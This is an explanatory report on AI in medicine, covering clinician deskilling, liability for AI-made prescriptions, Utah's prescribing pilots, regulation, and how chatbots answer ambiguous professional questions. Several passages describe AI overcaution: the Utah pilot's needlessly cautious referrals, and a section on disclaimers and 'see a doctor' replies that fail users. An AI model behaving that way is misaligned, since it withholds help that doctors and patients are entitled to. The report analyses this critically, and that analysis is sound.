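AI systems that refer only doubtful cases to doctors would give them more practice with such cases, but doctors may need to see many ordinary headaches before they can tell when something about a patient is odd.

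### Practice without AI and training with it

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and measure separately how well doctors do with and without it. Time without AI may not be enough. In Poland, doctors performed almost half of colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and detection fell in those procedures. In Japan, detection did not fall with a similar mix of AI and non-AI procedures. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to different amounts of practice without AI could help explain the difference.

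Measuring unaided performance would at least show a hospital whether its doctors have lost skill, but it takes a lot of cases. If an endoscopist finds adenomas in 25% of patients, the result from 100 colonoscopies has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. A hospital could therefore detect a 6-point fall across its whole staff, but not in one doctor.

Alternatively, radiologists could read a scan before they see the AI's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which pooled studies of lung scans, argues that this preserves their skill. Reading first added an average of 78 seconds per scan, though that difference could be due to chance. But people may still look less carefully when they know that help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

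AI can also help people learn to interpret medical images. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to assess breast ultrasound images. Those who practised with AI scored 52, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, trainees did best when they used ChatGPT and then discussed the material with teachers. Their test was multiple-choice and did not involve scanning patients.

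There is less evidence that AI can teach people to read a situation. In *Application of an AI-enhanced interactive virtual clinical reasoning training system*, trainee orthodontists who used an AI system that took them from patient interview to treatment plan analysed cases better than those who learned in small groups, but the researchers tested them immediately afterwards and not on real patients. In *Generative AI–Assisted Simulation Training Is Associated with Higher Post-Intervention Diagnostic Communication Scores*, medical students practised telling simulated patients that they had diabetes, obesity or breast cancer. The students then did better with human actors than they had before the training, but there was no control group, so they may have improved simply because they had already taken the test once.

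Simulated patients could still help with the family doctor's problem. A trainee could practise with one who complains of headaches and mentions trouble at home only when asked a careful question. The AI would play the patient, so the trainee would have to do the interpreting.

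## Who answers for a decision made under uncertainty

When a doctor's treatment goes wrong, the patient can ask the doctor why, complain to a licensing board or sue. It is less clear whom to ask when an AI system chose the treatment, or when a doctor approved a choice the system had already made. The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman think answering for such choices is the part of the job doctors should keep, however accurate AI becomes.

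UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an argument published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. According to that argument, AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosing written cases, but deciding what to do next means choosing which risks a particular patient should run, and that choice has no single correct answer. Guidelines rest on trials, and real patients often differ from trial participants. A patient may have several diseases at once, or want something the trial didn't measure. Good doctors therefore often depart from the textbook answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

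According to Parsons and Rodman, to really own a decision a doctor must still reason about it and have a stake in how it turns out. They write that a doctor who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly. The family doctor who suspects abuse, for example, will probably see the patient again, whether her partner finds the note or it protects her.

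### Stakes, institutions and signatures

A doctor's stake in a decision differs from the patient's, so it improves the decision only when it favours the choice that is in the patient's interests. A frail patient who goes home risks dying there, while the doctor who agrees to it risks a complaint. A doctor who fears the complaint may keep the patient in hospital. Bail judges facing re-election also had more at stake, and they became more willing to detain people, with little benefit.

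Institutions can have a stake too, since a hospital can pay damages and a company can lose permission to operate. They can usually afford more compensation than one doctor, and their corrections can reach more patients. A doctor who learns from a dosing mistake changes their own practice, while a company that finds the same mistake in its software can fix it for every patient.

An institution has more trouble explaining why someone chose a particular option for a particular patient. If a man dies after an operation he was reluctant to have, his family may want to hear from a person who knew of his reluctance and weighed it. That is a good reason to keep a doctor in charge of choices that depend on a patient's aims, but a weaker reason to have a doctor approve every repeat prescription for blood pressure tablets, where most patients mainly want the right tablets.

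A doctor's signature alone also guarantees little. Suppose a clinic gives a doctor two hours to approve 240 prescription renewals prepared by an AI system, which leaves 30 seconds for each. One patient's record omits a second drug that the patient takes from another clinic. The doctor reads a tidy summary and signs, and the patient has a serious bleed. The doctor had a stake in the decision but no real chance to reason about it, and so did not own it by Parsons and Rodman's own conditions. A court or licensing board might still treat the decision as the doctor's because of the signature. LaRocco and colleagues warn that clinicians could become the "de facto accountability layer" for AI actions that they cannot verify.

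### A survey of 136 prescribers

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Few supported AI that prescribes without a clinician's approval. Refilling low-risk drugs had the most support, at 23.5% for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. Support was 5% or less for high-risk refills and all new prescriptions.

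The researchers then asked about systems that refer low-confidence cases to a clinician. Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without this safeguard. Respondents also rated the safety of two such systems against one that never refers a case, on a scale where 3 meant equally safe and higher scores meant safer. The average rating was 3.71 for a system with well-calibrated confidence and 2.06 for one with poorly calibrated confidence. Respondents apparently thought that referrals based on unreliable confidence were more dangerous than no referrals, perhaps because clinicians would relax and assume that the system sent them the risky cases.

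They didn't agree on who should set the confidence level. Together, regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies that include patients got 59.5% of the choices, while AI companies got 5.3%.

Respondents also said what they would want to see when a case reached them. The AI was uncertain in one scenario because several drugs were defensible and the evidence favoured none, and in the other because its training data included few similar patients.

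| What the screen should show | Several drugs are defensible | Few similar patients in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs, each with a confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's data, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Most respondents, 59.8%, thought the two situations called for fundamentally different approaches, and 22.7% would have handled them the same way. Abstention was the most popular choice when the AI lacked knowledge but fell short of a majority. Some clinicians wrote that they wanted both. These are preferences, and clinicians may not know which display helps them most. In the experiment on deferral, withholding a wrong prediction did not reduce missed treatment.

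Finally, respondents read four stories in which an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient each were. In two stories, the AI neither reported its confidence nor referred the case. In the other two, it did both, and the clinician agreed with the AI and wrote down why.

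In every story, respondents on average blamed the three organisations more than the two individuals. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed anyway. When the AI had acted alone, respondents blamed its maker 0.29 points more if the AI had reported high confidence than if it had reported low confidence. When the clinician had approved the prescription, respondents blamed the clinician 0.16 points less if the AI had reported high confidence. Patients always got the least blame, even though they had consented to the use of AI.

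The comparison between organisations and individuals averages clinicians with patients, so it may understate how responsible respondents thought clinicians were. If the clinician scored 4, the patient 0 and each organisation 3, individuals would average 2 and organisations 3, even though the clinician had the highest score. LaRocco and colleagues also conclude that clinicians accept more liability when they can see the AI's confidence. But clinicians had approved the prescription only in the stories where they could see that confidence, so the approval may be what raised the blame.

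Most respondents worked in a single university-associated hospital system, so other prescribers might answer differently. LaRocco and colleagues think people with strong objections may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also had a personal interest in who was blamed. In the written comments, they worried most about being blamed themselves, and one wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

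LaRocco and colleagues propose dividing liability by the kind of uncertainty. If a case was ambiguous because several drugs were defensible, the clinician who chose one should answer for it. If the case was beyond the system's competence and the system acted anyway, the developer should. This is fairer than blaming whoever signed off on the decision, but it depends on telling the two kinds apart, and Kirchhof and colleagues pointed out that current measures may do this poorly. The developer also builds the system that labels each case, and would save money if more cases were labeled ambiguous. An outside body would have to check the labels against past cases.

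They also ask that each prescription come with a record of the AI's reasoning that others can audit. They accept that a system with all these safeguards would look more like a closely supervised adviser than an autonomous prescriber. The only published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing they know of had a similar limit. An algorithm read transplant patients' laboratory results and prescribed a drug to prevent a dangerous immune reaction, but a physician could veto the prescription.

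### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone further than the clinicians in the survey would like. In January 2026 it announced that an AI agent made by the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. The agent can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

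The plan assumes AI should settle clear cases and refer doubtful ones, but the pilot began more cautiously. Physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients (Mello, 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). The company will check a 10% sample of cases in the second phase and random cases in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

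In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and called the others too cautious. Out of every 100 requests, the physicians and the AI agreed on about 85. The AI was more cautious in about 9, and the physicians were in about 6.

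When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case and usually sided with the AI. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians approved. Requiring only one approval is a lenient standard, but the result also suggests that some of the AI's apparent mistakes were disagreements between physicians.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged a small sample of cases using information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a side effect, the reviewer might not have known to ask either. Utah has started an independent review. After about three months, the state reported on its status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of a serious safety incident and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers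 had found possible weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately.

The question of who answers for mistakes will be harder in the later phases. If 3% of renewals are still ones that neither physician would approve, 1,000 renewals would include about 30 of them. Many might be harmless, since a missing laboratory result often turns out to be normal, but a 10% sample would include only about 3, and no doctor would have looked at the other 27.

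The contract settles part of the question of who would answer for those. Under Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months with the option of one extension:

- people whom the AI harms keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have against Doctronic
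- the state will not discipline a clinician who merely appears as the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient
- Doctronic covers any claims against the state offices involved

The prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who made no decision. Parsons and Rodman would say that nobody owns it. But the agreement does roughly what the surveyed clinicians wanted, because it avoids disciplining a doctor for something the doctor didn't control and leaves the company that controls it open to lawsuits.

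Those lawsuits might not succeed. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says it is unclear whether Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has yet asked a court to decide. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but that would help an injured patient only if the company were shown to be liable.

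The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and asked for the pilot to be suspended. According to TechTarget, the board argued that renewing a prescription requires reassessing the patient, for instance to adjust the dose or look for side effects. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, and it has since set up a joint working group with the board. The board has a point about some patients. Renewing a thyroid tablet that someone has taken for ten years may require little judgment, but renewing an antidepressant can be the only time anyone asks whether it still helps.

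Mello also warned that a company could expand an AI system after its approval without the same scrutiny. Utah did go through a new approval for its next step. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which another company, Nolla Health, uses AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams, a category that almost none of the surveyed clinicians supported. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample. The system can choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance, and it doesn't cover severe acne. These limits partly serve the purpose of a confidence threshold, because they keep whole categories of difficult cases away from the AI.

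### American federal law

A state can waive only its own laws. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether federal law lets anything other than a licensed human prescribe. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has signalled that it won't intervene in Utah. The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA not intervening.

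H.R. 238, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would remove some of this doubt. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if state law authorises it and the FDA has approved or cleared it. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) notes that the bill would permit prescribing without human sign-off. The bill comes closest to the view that AI should compute the uncertainty and act, since it does not itself require the system to refer doubtful cases, though a state or the FDA could add that requirement. It also leaves open who pays when a prescription does harm.

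The FDA's existing rules are mostly based on the assumption that a professional makes the decision. Software that supports a doctor's decision can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. If the advice comes from a black box, the software counts as a device and needs clearance, as a chart in *Regulatory and Policy Landscape* shows. LaRocco and colleagues report that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on these tools separates regulated from unregulated software more clearly and puts autonomous agents in the regulated group. They add that the FDA has not yet cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

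Under the new guidance, the FDA also no longer intends to regulate software as a device when it gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That makes sense for a drug that every guideline recommends, but somebody has to decide beforehand that only one option is appropriate, and doctors often disagree about that. The software must also let a doctor review the reasons for its recommendation, but a doctor with 30 seconds per case may never read them.

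### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

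The high-risk category includes many medical devices, systems that assess students' work, and systems that help judges interpret facts and law. The oversight rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

For courts, the Act's preamble supports leaving interpretation to professionals. It states that AI may assist judges but a human must make the final decision. For medicine, the Act does not specify which of the three views applies. A hospital could let AI settle clear cases, or even all cases, if somebody competent could intervene.

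These rules would help the doctor with 240 renewals more than a rule that only required a signature. If the clinic gave that doctor no time to check, it would be hard to call the oversight effective, and the clinic would share the blame. But the Act can't ensure that an overseer notices a mistake. The Pakistani physicians who followed planted errors had taken a course on evaluating AI output, so being aware of automation bias is not enough.

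### Licensing AI like a doctor

Several American researchers would replace the device rules with a licence. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published the fullest version in *JAMA* on 29 April 2026, despite Wachter and Emanuel's dispute about autonomous AI. In IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), which reprints the article's opening, the three define autonomous clinical AI as agents that decide about care without a clinician reviewing each case. They argue that the shortage of clinicians creates urgent demand for such agents, and that existing rules do not suit systems that change over time or systems that can do many tasks.

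Bergman explained the steps for licensing an AI to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The AI would first need to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases, as they do for a trainee doctor. If it did well, it would get a licence for defined tasks in that setting, which might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe alone. The licence would need renewal every year or two, and the AI would hand over serious cases and anything outside its permitted tasks.

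Licensing AI for specific tasks is a version of the view that AI should settle clear cases and refer the rest. The licence sets those tasks in advance, so safety depends less on the system's confidence in each case. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would issue the certificates, which states would have to accept.

The exam is probably the least useful part, because an exam with right answers can't show whether a system respects a patient's refusal of a biopsy. The supervised period could test that if the reviewers recorded what each patient wanted and whether the plan matched it. If they recorded only whether they agreed with the AI, the results would have the same limits as Utah's.

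Licensing also partly answers Parsons and Rodman. The company that sells an AI system fears losing the system's licence, even though the system itself doesn't, and can change the system in response. That pressure works only for harms that somebody reports. The regulator will probably hear about a wrong dose that sends a patient to hospital, but probably not about a patient who stops coming because she felt unheard in a consultation.

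The licensing proposals differ on who should be responsible for mistakes. Bergman and colleagues give substantial responsibility to the institution that uses the AI. It would have to test the system on its own patients, because a developer's good results may not hold there, and set up procedures for referring cases and reporting harm. In the earlier proposal by Bressman and colleagues, liability shifts as the AI gains independence. According to Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner*, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for high-risk or restricted tasks, and the developer for lower-risk tasks that the AI does with some autonomy.

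The two approaches can fit together. Suppose an AI is licensed to treat adults with stable high blood pressure. If a clinic lets the AI treat a pregnant woman, the clinic should answer for the result, because it went outside the licence. If the AI gives the wrong dose to a patient whom the licence covers, the developer should answer for it. And if a doctor had time to examine the case, knew what the patient wanted and chose a risky option with her, the doctor should explain that choice.

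Other proposals would reduce what companies have to pay. The model state law in Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* would cap damages for harms such as pain and suffering when a company has followed the rules of a state pilot. The cap is meant to encourage companies to enter the market, which could help patients without a doctor. But it would also make injured patients bear more of the cost of the AI's mistakes, even though the clinicians in the survey held patients least responsible.

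## How general-purpose AI assistants handle ambiguous professional questions

Licences and pilot contracts suit AI systems that do one job, such as renewing prescriptions. But Emily, the GP who told ChatGPT about a tense phone call, used a general chatbot, as other professionals do when they have a hard case and nobody free to discuss it. If they describe the problem without saying what kind of answer they want, the chatbot's default behaviour determines whether they get a verdict, a question, several interpretations or advice to ask somebody else.

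### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI (2025) sets out its defaults in the Model Spec, a public document with many sample replies. Anthropic's counterpart for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), relies less on rules and more on explaining the company's reasons. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi lists being "calibrated" among the constitution's standards of honesty. The Model Spec and the constitution differ most on how readily a model should give an opinion or refer someone to a professional.

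| Situation | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure | Say so in everyday words, without percentages unless someone asks for them | Be calibrated |
| Context is missing | Ask, or answer and state the assumption, depending on what a wrong guess would cost | Ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous |
| People hold several views | Give the strongest case for each significant view, and usually take no side on moral questions | Offer an opinion where relevant, as a knowledgeable friend would |
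| The question is medical, legal or financial | Give information but no definitive advice, with a short disclaimer | Speak frankly, and refer people when it is useful |

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave this way. OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

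OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone can't tell a model when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 0, −2 and −8 points, and the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The average scores are then

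$$\text{confident: } 12p - 8 \qquad \text{hedged: } 5p - 2$$

so the model should give no answer when $p$ is below 40%, hedge between 40% and about 86%, and sound confident above that. If a confident mistake cost 20 points, as it might with a drug dose, the model would have to be about 95% sure before it dropped the hedge. OpenAI does ask for more explicit hedging when the stakes are high, but it leaves the numbers open.

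Hedging in everyday words makes calibration harder to check. But a hospital could still collect 100 replies that include "I think" and 100 that include no hedge, and count how many in each group were right. If 70 of the hedged replies and 95 of the others were right, "I think" would be a useful warning, but doctors could ignore it if the counts were 85 and 86.

OpenAI's list of reasons why a model may be uncertain has a more serious gap for professionals. The list covers limited knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear instructions, questions that nobody can answer definitively, and predictions. None of these clearly describes a doctor who knows the facts of four visits and wonders whether they amount to a "suspicion" of abuse. The entry on unanswerable questions comes closest, but its examples are private information, subjective experiences and what might have happened in history.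 A separate rule on neutrality covers disagreement, and its examples include public controversies such as taxes on the wealthy. A model could follow both rules and still treat "suspicion" as having one meaning, because the doctor's question looks neither uncertain nor controversial.

The Spec is more helpful on missing context. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that there are others. If someone sends a blurred photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should ask for the drug's name, because a wrong guess could do harm. By that standard, a chatbot should ask the family doctor at least one question before giving advice about the record.

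The rule on regulated advice suits patients better than doctors. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gets dizzy on standing up. An acceptable reply explains that a drop in blood pressure typically causes this and mentions when to see a doctor. Replying "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule. A GP asking about a patient with the same symptom would want the likely diagnosis, and advice to see a doctor would be useless. Companies that build software on OpenAI's models can switch this default off. Under the Spec, ordinary users can't, though they can get percentages by asking for them.

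In November 2026 OpenAI began offering software developers versions of its models for healthcare. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports that some of them can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find. This feature should help doctors find missing facts more than it helps them interpret the facts they have.

*Claude's Constitution* opposes fixed rules such as always recommending professional help when an emotional topic comes up. It argues that a model trained to follow such a rule even when it doesn't help the person could learn a much broader lesson, that protecting itself matters more than the person's needs. This argument is based on a present understanding of training and may be wrong. The document also accepts that clear rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, which matters to a hospital that has to check a system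 before using it.

Usage policies are rules for customers. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite* describes the version of OpenAI's usage policy published on 29 October 2025. The policy prohibits tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, and it prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine and law without human review. A GP who asks about a patient and then decides what to do probably satisfies both conditions, so the policy has little effect on the assistant's reply.

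### Ambiguity collapse

In 2023 an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". Staff asked ChatGPT about the books instead of reviewing each one. A librarian might have wondered whether a novel that mentions an assault in one sentence "depicts" a sex act, and asked colleagues or parents. ChatGPT's answers could settle that question for every book without anyone discussing it.

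The example comes from *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026), which defines ambiguity collapse as a language model producing only one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people normally negotiate and justify a meaning. The definition covers vague terms, such as "tall", and terms with several distinct meanings, such as "harmful", which can refer to bodies, feelings or reputations. It excludes words with one clearly correct sense in context.

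People and institutions also regularly settle what ambiguous terms mean, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. But they think models differ from people in three ways: one model can apply the same reading to an enormous number of questions, users tend to treat its polished answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author to challenge or procedure for appeal. The claim about users is the least certain. In the experiment where doctors answered questions with and without a language model, they rejected about a third of its correct corrections, so professionals don't treat every answer as final.

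The paper lists nine risks at three levels. In professional work, they might look like this:

| Level | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | A doctor stops weighing other explanations for a patient's visits |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | A law student never learns to argue both readings of "carries" |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | A company's training choices influence what a statute means |
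| Output | Epistemic narrowing | A borderline essay gets a firm label, and the other readings disappear |
| Output | Normative smuggling | A hiring tool ranks "qualified" applicants by its own standard, and the list looks neutral |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | A chatbot's wording enters a patient's record, and later doctors take it as settled |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | All chatbots give the same reading, so few people meet another |
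| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | Two clinics' chatbots use "suspected abuse" differently, and colleagues misunderstand each other |
| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | Professionals lose patience with questions that have no quick answer |

The list describes what could go wrong, and the evidence for its entries is uneven. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite only popular warnings about reliance on AI as evidence of diminished tolerance. One of their examples of pedagogical erosion is also weaker than it looks. A Khan Academy chatbot, speaking as Gatsby, told a student that the green light in *The Great Gatsby* "represents my yearning for the past and my hope to reunite with Daisy". Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this treats an open symbol as settled, but Gatsby might well say that, and a teacher could ask the class whether to believe him.

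Monoculture comes from models agreeing too much, while the breakdown of shared meaning can come from models disagreeing. Which is the bigger problem probably depends on the question.

### Tests that doctors disagree about

Chatbots disagree a great deal on some medical questions. Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, reports on an October 2026 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Researchers from Ben-Gurion University and Clalit Health Services in Israel gave six leading AI models hundreds of scenarios based on recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against low-value tests and treatments.

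The models recommended against unnecessary tests or treatments 94.6% of the time, and against necessary ones in only 0.6% of cases. They did worse where medical guidance is disputed, and Dean Ariel, one of the researchers, said that they err mainly "where we doctors ourselves hesitate". They recommended an unnecessary electrocardiogram in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and an unnecessary ultrasound in 42.8% of responses about small thyroid nodules found by chance.

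On the disputed tests, the score depends on whose guidance counts as correct. A chatbot that recommends the ultrasound may be repeating what some specialists believe, so 42.8% isn't an error rate in the way that a rate of wrong drug doses would be. The figure might even fairly reflect the medical literature.

The rate of unnecessary test recommendations varied widely around that average, from below 10% to 80% for identical cases, depending on the chatbot. A doctor reading a single reply couldn't tell that the advice depended on the chatbot. A reply that described the dispute could be the same from every chatbot, and it would be more useful to a doctor who has to explain the choice to a patient. The percentages count only recommendations, so they don't show how often replies also mentioned the dispute.

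The researchers also want to know whether models keep to good advice when a patient insists on a test. Studies of moral questions suggest that how someone presents a case can matter a lot.

### Verdicts that depend on how someone tells the story

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They had one AI model rewrite each story without changing the conflict. Two people who checked 100 of the rewritten stories agreed that the conflict was intact in all of them. Four other models then decided who was at fault. These were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5, all of which their makers have since replaced.

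Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather in the story, changed the models' verdicts 7.5% of the time, about as often as one would expect from asking the same question again. Telling the story from another point of view changed them 24.3% of the time. Verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous conflicts, especially when nobody seemed to be at fault. The models blamed the narrator more if the narrator added that other people disapproved, and attempts at self-justification often backfired.

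The retold versions also dropped the forum's vocabulary, which may explain some of the changes. Even so, two doctors describing the same four visits could get different advice if one writes "I'm worried about a patient" and the other writes "A GP is considering whether to record a suspicion".

Asking the question again is a poor safeguard. To measure how consistent each model was, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked it about the same story 15 times and calculated

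$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of replies that gave verdict $k$, one of five possible verdicts. The result is 0 if every reply is the same and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. A model that gave one verdict 12 times and another 3 times would score 0.31. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055, so they nearly always repeated themselves. But 37.9% of the dilemmas kept their verdict after small edits and changed it after a shift in point of view. A doctor who repeats a question in nearly the same words may therefore mistake a fragile answer for a firm one. Describing the case from the patient's side, or the partner's, would be a better test.

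The format of the request mattered even more. When the researchers changed only details such as whether the model gave its explanation before or after its verdict, the verdicts agreed 67.6% of the time. When they also let models reply freely, models gave the same verdict on a story in all three formats only 35.7% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from the scoring, because another model had to sort the free replies into categories, and two people who sorted a sample of them agreed on only 66%.

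The prompt's format also affected whether the models withheld a verdict. They did so mainly when they saw only the story, without instructions. When the researchers asked for a label, the models didn't reliably use the forum's option of replying that they needed more information. A doctor who demands a yes or a no may likewise make a chatbot less likely to ask about something important.

### When caution fails the user

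A chatbot can also be too careful. Anthropic tells Claude that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm. In one of OpenAI's samples, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, and a reply that only says the model isn't a licensed adviser breaks the Spec. In a good reply, the model still declines to decide, but it mentions that broad funds suit most people's goals better than individual shares and offers to set out the case for and against buying this company's. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of its ChatGPT models to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback.

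The complaint about caution is a good one. "See a doctor" doesn't help someone whose next appointment is three months away. A disclaimer on every reply doesn't help a doctor tell which replies to distrust, just as giving every breathless patient a 31% chance of pneumonia doesn't help a doctor tell which patients are more likely to have it. If a chatbot hedged equally on every test in the Israeli study, doctors would have less reason to follow its advice on the settled ones, where it was nearly always right.

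Presenting several views can also mislead. A doctor who asks whether antibiotics cure the common cold doesn't need the best case for each side. But user feedback is a poor guide to which caveats are unnecessary, because people can dislike a warning they needed.

### Four replies to a family doctor

Suppose a family doctor tells a chatbot about a patient who has come in four times this spring with headaches and stomach pains. The patient's account of her symptoms keeps changing, and her partner answers for her at appointments. The doctor asks whether to record a suspicion of abuse.

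The chatbot could give a verdict: "Yes. Record it, and hide the entry from her online record." A busy doctor can read that in a few seconds, and it follows British guidance. Adding other views on hiding the entry would make a settled point look open. But the reply assumes that the visits amount to a suspicion, which the doctor was unsure about. It also leaves out the partner, who may be sitting where he can see the screen.

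An assistant might give a percentage, such as "There is about a 40% chance that she is experiencing abuse." This conveys how worried to be, and it could persuade a doctor who had dismissed the idea to look again. But a general chatbot is unlikely to have calibrated the figure on similar cases in which the truth was later established. The figure might also change if the doctor described the case differently, and it doesn't answer the question about the record.

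The chatbot could instead set out several readings and what would favour each:

- She may have a physical illness such as migraine, which is more likely if the headaches follow a pattern or an examination finds something.
- She may be under stress from money, work or family, which is more likely if the pains come and go with events she can name.
- Her partner may be abusing or controlling her, which is more likely if she seems afraid of him, has injuries that don't fit her account, or speaks differently when he is out of the room.

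Listing three possible explanations avoids ambiguity collapse and gives the doctor something to investigate. But the list takes longer to read, and entries of equal length can look equally likely even when they aren't. The true explanation may be missing, or more than one may apply. The doctor still doesn't know what to do about the note and has to write something before the next patient comes in.

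A referral might read, "Please discuss this with your practice's safeguarding lead or a domestic abuse service." These people know what help is available locally, and the doctor can ask them to explain their advice. But if the reply contains only the referral, the doctor has nothing to act on until one of them responds. A chatbot that merely suggested consulting a professional would be worse, because the doctor is already a professional.

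OpenAI's defaults lean towards listing the possible readings, perhaps with a referral. Anthropic leaves the chatbot more room to say which reading it finds most convincing, which would help if it also gave its reasons.

A better reply would combine parts of all four. It could start by saying the guidance is clear that any entry should be hidden and that the partner mustn't see the doctor type it. It could then say that the partner's behaviour is a reason for concern, ask whether the doctor can see the patient alone, and list the possible interpretations, starting with the one that fits best. It could suggest calling the safeguarding lead if the doctor is still unsure. If the patient seemed to be in immediate danger, the reply should begin with how to get help and leave the interpretations for later.
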